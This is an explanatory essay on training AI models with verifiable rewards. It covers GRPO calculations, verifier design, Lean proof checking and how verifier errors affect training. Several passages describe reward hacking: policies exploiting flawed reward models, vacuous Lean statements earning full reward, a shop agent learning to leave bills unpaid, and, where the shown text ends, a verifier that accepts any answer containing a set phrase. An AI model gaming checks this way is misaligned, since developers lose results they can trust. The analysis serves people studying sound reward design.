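# What makes an AI task verifiable for training, and whether outcome rewards are enough

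## How a checked result trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models on tasks whose results a computer can check. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers supply the tasks and a way to check results, but they don't have to write solutions for the model to copy. Kyars's *What is RLVR?*, the preface to a 2026 reference book on the method, lists its main areas as mathematics, code, formal proofs, tool use and environments for AI agents, which are models that act over many steps, for example by running commands or searching the web.

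Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. These are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77.

Researchers call the model being trained the **policy**, a mathematical term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, an action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An **episode** is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. The **verifier** is the procedure that checks the result and gives the episode a number, called its **reward**.

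In Lambert's example, the policy puts its final number in a box, as in typeset mathematics, so that a simple search pattern can extract it. The verifier compares the number with 77 and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier is often a set of tests. A function that should compute Fibonacci numbers might have to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and any program that does so earns the reward, however the policy wrote it. NVIDIA's *Task Verification*, a documentation page for its training toolkit NeMo Gym, describes verification as one function that returns a number, and designers can convey what they want from the model only through that number.

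### One training step

Training needs a rule for turning marks into changes in the model. The best known is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

Suppose the policy answers the prime-number problem eight times, and two of the answers end in 77. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. GRPO then gives each answer an *advantage*:

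advantage = (reward − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, for a correct answer and (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, for a wrong one. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two correct answers more probable and those of the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. DeepSeek's version of the rule also limits how much a single step can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

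The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are correct:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no correct answers | none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
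| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | no wrong answers |

A rare correct answer gets a large advantage, but its question does not produce a larger update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong marks, the update from one question equals the standard deviation of the marks multiplied by a contrast between the correct and wrong answers. The contrast gives the direction of the update. The standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, where G is the number of answers and k the number of correct ones, and it is largest when half the answers are correct.

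When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the multiplier is zero because every reward equals the mean. The question then doesn't change the model, since this method needs both right and wrong answers to compare.

Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the policy solves 5% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous in about 66% of cases. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using one small model's recorded success rate over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With groups of 64, the figure was still 17%, and 11.2% of the problems would produce no update at any group size because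 the model had solved them either every time or never. These calculations use one model's fixed success rates, and the share in a real training run shifts as the model improves. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes how developers routinely discard tasks that a model always or never solves. The calculations explain why, since such tasks produce no update even with a perfect answer key.

### Verifiers and reward models

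Before RLVR, rewards for language models usually came from a **reward model**. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second neural network to predict those choices and use its score as the reward. This suits requests that have no single right answer. Lambert's example is a prompt asking for an explanation of opportunity cost. A good response has to be clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and developers can't check that by comparing strings.

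But a reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training can push a policy towards answers that the model overrates. DeepSeek said it kept neural reward models out of the reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, where a policy gains reward through a flaw in the check. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the report on a family of open language models, tested adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's output. On grade-school mathematics, the verifier alone gave better results, and the combination made performance noisier.

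Rule-based checks and model judges are less separate in practice than the textbook contrast suggests. One of NVIDIA's example verifiers for mathematics first uses a software library to test whether two expressions are equivalent, then uses a language model to catch cases the library misses. The language model is a judge, but it is given the right answer, so its job is much narrower than scoring an essay. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases where results were easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced the single-score reward model with one that writes an assessment guided by a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer.

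### Outcome rewards and process rewards

The prime-number verifier reads one number at the end of the answer, so it gives an **outcome reward**, which depends only on the final result of an episode. A **process reward** depends on the intermediate steps.

Suppose a model is asked to sum the primes below 20 and lists them as 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 17 and 19. It wrongly includes 4 and 9 and leaves out 13, but since 4 + 9 = 13, it still gets the correct sum, 77. It therefore receives an outcome reward of 1. A process reward could penalize the incorrect list and still reward the correct addition.

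*DeepSeekMath* describes how GRPO handles each kind of reward. With outcome rewards, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the faulty list becomes more probable along with the correct addition. With process rewards, a separate model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A bad step therefore lowers the advantage of tokens in that step and earlier ones, but doesn't affect later tokens.

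In DeepSeek's comparison, which used a model with 1.3 billion parameters, very small by current standards, process rewards did better than outcome rewards. But process rewards require something to score the steps, and DeepSeek used a learned reward model, which has the weakness already described. When DeepSeek trained its much larger reasoning model a year later, it left out process scoring. Agent training also typically rewards the final answer or the success of the task, according to *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), although some researchers add rewards for single tool calls or have a model judge the steps.

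### From a name to a standard method

Rewarding a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, and several research groups applied it to language models in 2022 and 2023. *Tülu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. Its developers nearly called the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but chose "verifiable" because a task can have a reliable check without having a single correct answer. For example, a program only has to pass its tests.

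Lambert and colleagues trained on only about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with checkable constraints on the response. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so RLVR does not require GRPO. Scores rose on the skills the verifiers covered, but the team warned that the average across all its tests did not always rise too.

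The success of two reasoning models made the method standard. These were OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked examples. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags, but not on what the reasoning contained. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts that nobody had demonstrated to the model.

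R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward did not measure legibility. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the text readable.

By late 2026 the episodes had become much longer and the results more varied. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of an open model with 375 billion parameters. The developers used a variant of GRPO to train a separate specialist for each of five areas, then merged the specialists into one model. The search specialist searches over many turns and submits an answer, which a model judge compares with the known one. By the end of training its episodes averaged about 62,000 tokens,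 most of them text from the search tools. The tool-use specialist works on a copy of a real database, sometimes while another language model plays the customer, and its reward combines programmed checks on the final state of the database with a model's grading. The office-work specialist produces files, which a model judge scores against the criteria for the task.

Many of these rewards are fractions rather than a simple right or wrong, and GRPO handles them with the same formula. Not all of them are pure outcome rewards, because the developers subtracted penalties for malformed or invented tool calls. On office work, the average reward after penalties rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the score for the work itself rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the improvement in the reward therefore came from avoiding penalties.

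An episode could be longer still. Suppose an agent runs a small shop for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, bargaining with suppliers and answering complaints. On the last day, a program reads the shop's bank balance and returns it as the reward. The program is fast and gives the same reading every time. GRPO could be applied unchanged, using the mean and standard deviation of the balances from eight simulated years to compute eight advantages. But each advantage would apply equally to every decision in its year, so a clever order in March would get the same credit as brushing off a customer in June. The balance also shows only how much money the shop has at the end, not how the money came in. This raises the question of whether the task is verifiable.

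## What it takes for a task to be verifiable

The simulated shop meets most of the published criteria for a verifiable task, even though few owners would judge a manager by the bank balance alone. The best-known criteria come from three essays, each with a different starting point.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei used the term *asymmetry of verification* for the gap between the effort of finding a solution and the effort of checking it. A Sudoku puzzle can take many attempts to solve, but a finished grid is trivial to check. A team of engineers might spend years building a website like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks have almost no gap, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. Checking can also be harder than finding a solution, as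 when fact-checking an essay takes longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

Wei then listed five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
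4. Low noise: the verdict is "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible".
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* compared neural networks with early computers, which automated work that people could specify as a fixed routine, such as typing and bookkeeping. Neural networks can learn work that nobody knows how to write down as a routine, provided that something can score their attempts. Karpathy therefore asked how far an AI can practise a task, and set three conditions for its environment. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt.

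The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), argued that a task also needs *grindability*. Developers must be able to run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that they can replay and that always responds the same way to the same actions. Coding qualifies, because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the same software. Shopping on a live website doesn't qualify, because a company like Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout.

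### Three questions behind one word

These criteria overlap, but they mix three questions that have separate answers.

A task is **checkable** if developers can afford to run a procedure that judges a result and would give the same verdict if run again. This includes speed and scalability from Wei's list, and Karpathy's "rewardable".

A task is **practisable** if the policy can attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point, and each attempt takes few enough resources to make thousands feasible. Karpathy's "resettable" and "efficient" fall under this condition, as does all of grindability. Wei's list has no equivalent, because all five of its properties describe the check rather than the attempt.

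A check has **validity** to the extent that its results match what the designers want. The simulated shop is resettable, efficient, rewardable and grindable, but it could meet all four conditions even if the final balance were a poor measure of how well the agent ran the shop. Only Wei's list touches on validity, through objective truth and low noise.

The low-noise condition, however, covers two different faults. Suppose the program that reads the shop's balance is off by a random amount each time. This check is unreliable, but its errors tend to cancel out over thousands of episodes. Now suppose the program reads the balance exactly but ignores unpaid bills. This check is reliable but lacks validity. Its error favours the same behaviour every time, so training teaches the policy to leave bills unpaid, and more episodes won't correct it. Wei's wording also sets no minimum, so even a poor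 check is as tightly correlated with quality "as possible" if no better one is available.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats every verifier as only a proxy for what people intend. It rates checks on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Faithfulness is close to validity as defined here. Robustness matters too because a check that is valid at the start of training may stop being valid once the policy has had many chances to exploit the gap between the check and the designers' intent.

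A valid check also needs a definite standard to compare answers against. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people disagree about which answers are good, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. Such a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so if one reader would accept a summary and another would reject it, the verdict is wrong for one of them. Developers can fix a standard, such as the majority's view. That makes the check repeatable, but its validity then depends on whether the standard is a good one.

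Continuous reward concerns how much the policy can learn from a check, which none of the three questions quite covers. Right-or-wrong marks are enough for GRPO whenever some attempts at a question succeed and others fail. Finer marks matter most on hard tasks, where every attempt fails. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task in which models had to reproduce an experiment. With right-or-wrong marks, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and the ability seemed to appear all at once. Scores improved from GPT-3.5 onward when the check counted how many of 14 requirements an attempt met.

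The first check would have produced no update from a group of eight failed attempts. The second would have given a higher reward to an attempt that met six requirements than to one that met three. But according to the post, this finer check would not have helped much in 2023, because models' attempts were too poor to score very differently under any check. Whether a task looks suitable for training therefore depends partly on how good the model already is.

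### Six tasks compared

The three questions give different answers for the same task:

| Task | Can a verifier judge the result? | Can the policy practise the task? | Does the check measure what people want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes. A program checks the rows, columns and boxes almost instantly. | Yes, without limit. | Fully. The rules define a correct grid. |
| A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics | Yes, although a very long proof needs a powerful machine. | Yes. The policy can attempt the same statement any number of times. | Fully for the formal statement. For the intended theorem, only if the formal statement expresses it correctly. |
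| Code with unit tests | Yes, usually quickly. | Yes. Each attempt gets its own copy of the software. | Partly. Tests cover a sample of inputs and rarely measure how easy the code is to maintain. |
| A fact-checked essay | Slowly. Checking can take longer than writing. | Only up to a point. The policy can write endless drafts, but each one needs its own fact-check. | Partly. An accurate essay can still be badly argued. |
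| A new diet | Only after years of following many people. | Hardly. A trial can include many people at once, but nobody can restart it from the same point. | Well, if the trial measures long-term health. Poorly, if it measures weight after six weeks. |
| A year of running a shop | Yes. A program reads the balance. | Yes in a simulation. A real shop needs a year for each attempt, and its market never returns to the starting point. | Uncertain. The balance leaves out how the money came in, and luck moves it too. |

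The diet and the simulated shop are hard cases for opposite reasons. A long trial would measure the diet well but is far too slow for training. Developers can check the shop's balance immediately and have the agent repeat the year as often as they like, but the balance is a questionable measure.

Developers can often make a task easier to check or practise by accepting a less valid measure. They could reward a diet for the weight people lose in six weeks, which would shorten the wait from years to weeks but also favour crash diets. Replacing a real shop with a simulation makes practice possible, but the shop's balance then measures success with simulated customers. Patel's examples of tasks that are hard to simplify in these ways include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a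 thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it.

### Building a check in advance

The rules of Sudoku are enough to check a solution. For most other tasks, somebody has to build a check, and Wei points out that this work can make answers easier to check than to produce, even when they weren't before. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition mathematics problem. Reading unfamiliar code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases can find them quickly. Preparation sometimes helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous ones will confirm many answers, but a name missing from the list could still be right.

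The preparation is worthwhile because training repeats the same task so often. If an expert takes an hour to work out and confirm the answer to a problem, and the policy then attempts it 1,000 times, the expert's time comes to 3.6 seconds per attempt. When the model is used for ordinary work, a problem usually comes up only once, so the same check would take a full hour for a single answer.

Developers can also build working copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail for agents to practise on. Patel describes this as labour-intensive with current methods, but expects it to speed up once models can build the copies themselves. Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

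Whether a task is verifiable depends both on the task itself and on how much work people have put into answer keys, tests and simulators, and how well they did it. For example, a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it.

### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checking by computer is the strongest check of this kind. In Lean, mathematicians write definitions, theorem statements and proofs as code. When they compile the code, a core program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. A proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, so nobody has to read the proof. A training program can turn the kernel's result into a reward of 1 or 0.

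Proofs in ordinary language take much more work to mark. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, needed human referees. Its *Third Batch* (2026) scheduled roughly 30 experts for a week in October to grade five systems on ten problems, or 50 solutions if every system answered every problem. Their work included scoring exposition and attribution, which Lean does not check. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who conceived the project, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the previous round, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. By comparison, training DeepSeek's R1-Zero took more than five million marks.

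Lean lets someone who hasn't yet proved a step write "sorry" in its place and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes. A reward program that uses Lean as a verifier therefore has to reject proofs that rely on "sorry" or add convenient axioms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes careful checking of a theorem that belongs to a famous result in quantum complexity theory, for which language-model agents wrote all the Lean code. The team ran 68 automated checks on the axioms and 228 for unproven steps, and found that the main theorem depended only on three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the statement proved was identical to a target statement declared elsewhere.

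The kernel could not check whether that target matched the theorem in the original paper, so the team and one of the original paper's authors read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions.

A mismatch can be very small. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

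In training, this mistake would waste computing power but wouldn't teach the policy anything bad, because no proof of a false statement can pass and every attempt would receive 0. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be vacuously true and a one-line proof would earn the full reward.

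Lean saves the most human work when the statement is much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who knows Lean can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but Claude's formal proof took eleven days, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, and ran to about 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that an attempt to compile the proof ran out of memory, and that it compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

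Other statements are far longer. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, by the company Axiom, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions that the statement uses. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases in the classification, and considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable, because a mistaken definition would probably make so precise a theorem false and therefore unprovable. But the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

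Sometimes the formal theorem is different from the paper's main theorem. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

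A committee of five experts faced this problem with OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. The proof concerns whether the quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. In early November 2026 the committee was comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported on the result. According to the paper, a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether "the theorem proved is the one announced".

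The formal theorem that OpenAI initially offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The proof had been valid all along, but until it passed those tests it supported a smaller claim. A training run that used the original theorem as its verifier could in principle have given full reward to a construction that wasn't Yang–Mills theory.

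### Is there a verifier's law?

Wei drew a general claim from asymmetry of verification and called it the *verifier's law*. Under this law, the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

The most defensible reading of Wei's "proportional" is a ranking: if two tasks are alike in every other way, models learn the more verifiable one more easily. The word can't have its usual mathematical meaning, because Wei gives no numerical scale for verifiability or ease of training. The properties also can't all be necessary for training, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on right-or-wrong marks rather than continuous reward. Even the ranking is unclear when tasks differ in several properties, because Wei gives no way to decide whether a slow, exact check makes a task more verifiable than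 a quick, rough one.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the argument, because we can't tell from a sample made up almost entirely of verifiable tasks whether models learn unverifiable ones more slowly. Comparisons that keep the task the same and change the check are more informative. Lambert and colleagues made such a comparison on grade-school mathematics and found that a verifier alone beat a verifier combined with a reward model. Their result supports the ranking, though only for one kind of task.

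Wei also points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by an elaborate form of guessing and checking. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The problem has all five properties, and Wei predicted that AI would solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that prediction well, and even go a little beyond it, because Lean either accepts or rejects a finished proof and gives no partial credit. But AlphaEvolve's task was unusual because the system had to solve only one problem, and its method didn't have to work on any other. Training a model to solve a class of new problems is harder, and the law does not distinguish between the two kinds of task.

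Alperen Keles offers prime factorisation as a counterexample to the claim that anything verifiable can be solved. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Finding the two primes from 8,051 takes more work, and for numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers. In computer science, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check efficiently. If easy checking always made a problem easy to solve, P and NP would be the same, and most computer scientists doubt that they are. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* links the tasks that suit RLVR to NP.

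Wei's law applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", but this doesn't exclude factorising a large number, which is possible given enough time. If the phrase means "possible for a trained model", the law means only that models will solve whatever models can solve. The fifth property, continuous reward, is a better defence of the law, because a wrong guess at the factors gives little indication of how close it was. R1-Zero could learn without a continuous reward because it already solved some competition problems before training. On a huge number, every guess fails, so the policy learns nothing.

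Computer use, where an agent operates websites and applications, poses a more practical problem for the law. A program can easily confirm that an order went through or that a tax form reached the authorities, yet Patel observed in June 2026 that models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding or mathematics. Possible reasons include a shortage of good visual training data and the size of video, which takes about a million tokens per hour. Patel puts more weight than most on another reason, the lack of replayable copies of real websites, and expects rapid progress once models can build them. If that happens while the checks stay the same, it will be good evidence that the law needs a condition about opportunities for practice, which Wei's list lacks.

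A direct test of the ranking would train models on tasks that people can already do, using the same effort and similar data for each task and varying only how answers are checked. The ranking would be wrong if models learned just as easily from slow, disputed checks as from fast, undisputed ones. The second part of the law would be wrong if, after long training, models still couldn't solve a task that has all five properties and that people routinely solve.

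The industry's record can't replace such a test, because AI companies have put much of their effort into tasks with good checks. Faster progress on those tasks could come from better rewards, bigger budgets or both. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks, which would make any difference in progress between the two groups harder to see.

Even if the law holds, it applies only to what the verifier measures. It predicts that an agent trained on the simulated shop will become very good at finishing the year with a large bank balance. Whether the agent also becomes good at running a shop depends on how valid the balance is as a measure of that skill.

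## Checker errors and reward hacking

The difference between random and consistent errors in reading the shop's balance also matters for verifiers that mark work right or wrong. Such a verifier can accept a bad result (a **false positive**) or reject a good one (a **false negative**). Either error can be random or follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger may halt its progress or destroy abilities it already had, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

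Verifiers differ in how often they reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in the survey had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model doing the same job had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. Unit tests often err by accepting incorrect programs, since a program can fail on inputs that no test covers. If the designers care about sound reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps also counts as a false positive.

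### Errors that fall at random

Let *a* be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Let *b* be the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of slipping through and every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. The average rewards are then:

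correct answer: (1 − b) × 1 + b × 0 = 1 − b

wrong answer: a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0 = a

Training depends on the difference between the two:

signal = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers receive 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is the training signal. The policy is still rewarded more for correct answers, but by less than with a perfect verifier.

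If a and b add up to 1, the signal is zero and the rewards don't indicate which answers are correct. If their sum is more than 1, the signal is negative. For example, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, wrong answers earn 0.6 and correct ones earn 0.5, so training makes wrong answers more likely.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the effect but not its direction. Suppose the policy is right a quarter of the time, as in the prime-number example. In a large group with a perfect verifier, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 1 ÷ 0.433, or 2.31. The noisy verifier accepts 27.5% of all answers, so the standard deviation is 0.447 and the average advantages differ by 0.7 ÷ 0.447, or 1.57. The push towards correct answers is therefore about two-thirds as strong as with a perfect verifier.

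In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues derived this relationship and tested it on Python programming problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and randomly flipped the verifier's marks at rates they chose. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated every condition five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

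| False positive rate (a) | False negative rate (b) | Signal (1 − a − b) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the formula predicts. With a signal of 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 points from perfect marks. With a signal of zero it barely improved, and with a slightly negative signal it lost nearly all of its ability.

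The theory also predicts that any positive signal leads to the same final accuracy, with noise affecting only the speed. Training with a signal of 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect one. The experiment can't confirm that noisy runs catch up, because it ended while they were still behind. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy, but many developers use one. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, training settles short of perfect accuracy, at a level that depends on the signal. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a fixed training budget and a drift penalty in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, with large differences between models.

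Of the two runs with a signal of 0.3, the one with false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues advise developers to treat false positives as the more dangerous error, but their theory doesn't explain the result well. It predicts that late in training, accuracy improves faster when there are no false negatives, which would favour the run that did worse. The runs may have been too short for that stage to matter.

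Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In another study in the survey, researchers flipped the marks on 40% of questions, which leaves a signal of 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean marks. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Correct answers that the checker rejects

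Real checkers tend to make errors on particular kinds of answers rather than at random. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based mathematics checker had marked wrong, and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. The researchers read 200 of these and found only one that was wrong. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't the false negative rate *b*, which is a share of the correct ones. The main causes of the errors were words in place of symbols and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

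These errors do the most harm on hard questions. If only one of eight answers is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the question produces no update. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct answer to about 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for about 35%. Roughly one question in seven therefore produced no update only because the checker had rejected a correct answer.

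One remedy is to have a small language model recheck answers that the rules reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. They also point out that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the second checker accepts. This matters because fixing false negatives can introduce false positives.

### Did random rewards work?

A verifier that assigns rewards by coin toss has a = b = 0.5. Its signal is zero, so training with it should not improve a model. Results in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) appeared to contradict this. Training with random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

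Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to a side effect of GRPO. The algorithm limits the percentage by which one step can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Even random rewards could therefore strengthen habits that the model already had. One such habit, reasoning in code without running it, rose from 65% of answers to over 90%.

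A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*: the model's training data had included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Neither model completed any problems from a newly released benchmark.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones, quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. The formula predicts this order, since the signal is 1 for correct rewards, 0 for random rewards and −1 for inverted rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation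 by identifying layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

Memory may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report such gains in Llama models too, and calculate that the ratio limit is too weak to provide a useful signal by itself. But most of their experiments also used MATH-500, so the same result on newly written problems would be more convincing. The cause of the gains remains in dispute. The experiment on new problems is the better guide for a developer choosing a verifier, and in that experiment random rewards were no substitute for correct ones.

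### Errors that the policy can trigger

The derivation assumed that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every answer containing a certain phrase. Answers without the phrase still earn an average of 0.8 if correct and 0.1 if wrong. Answers with it always earn 1.0, so the policy gets more reward by including the phrase than by answering correctly without it.

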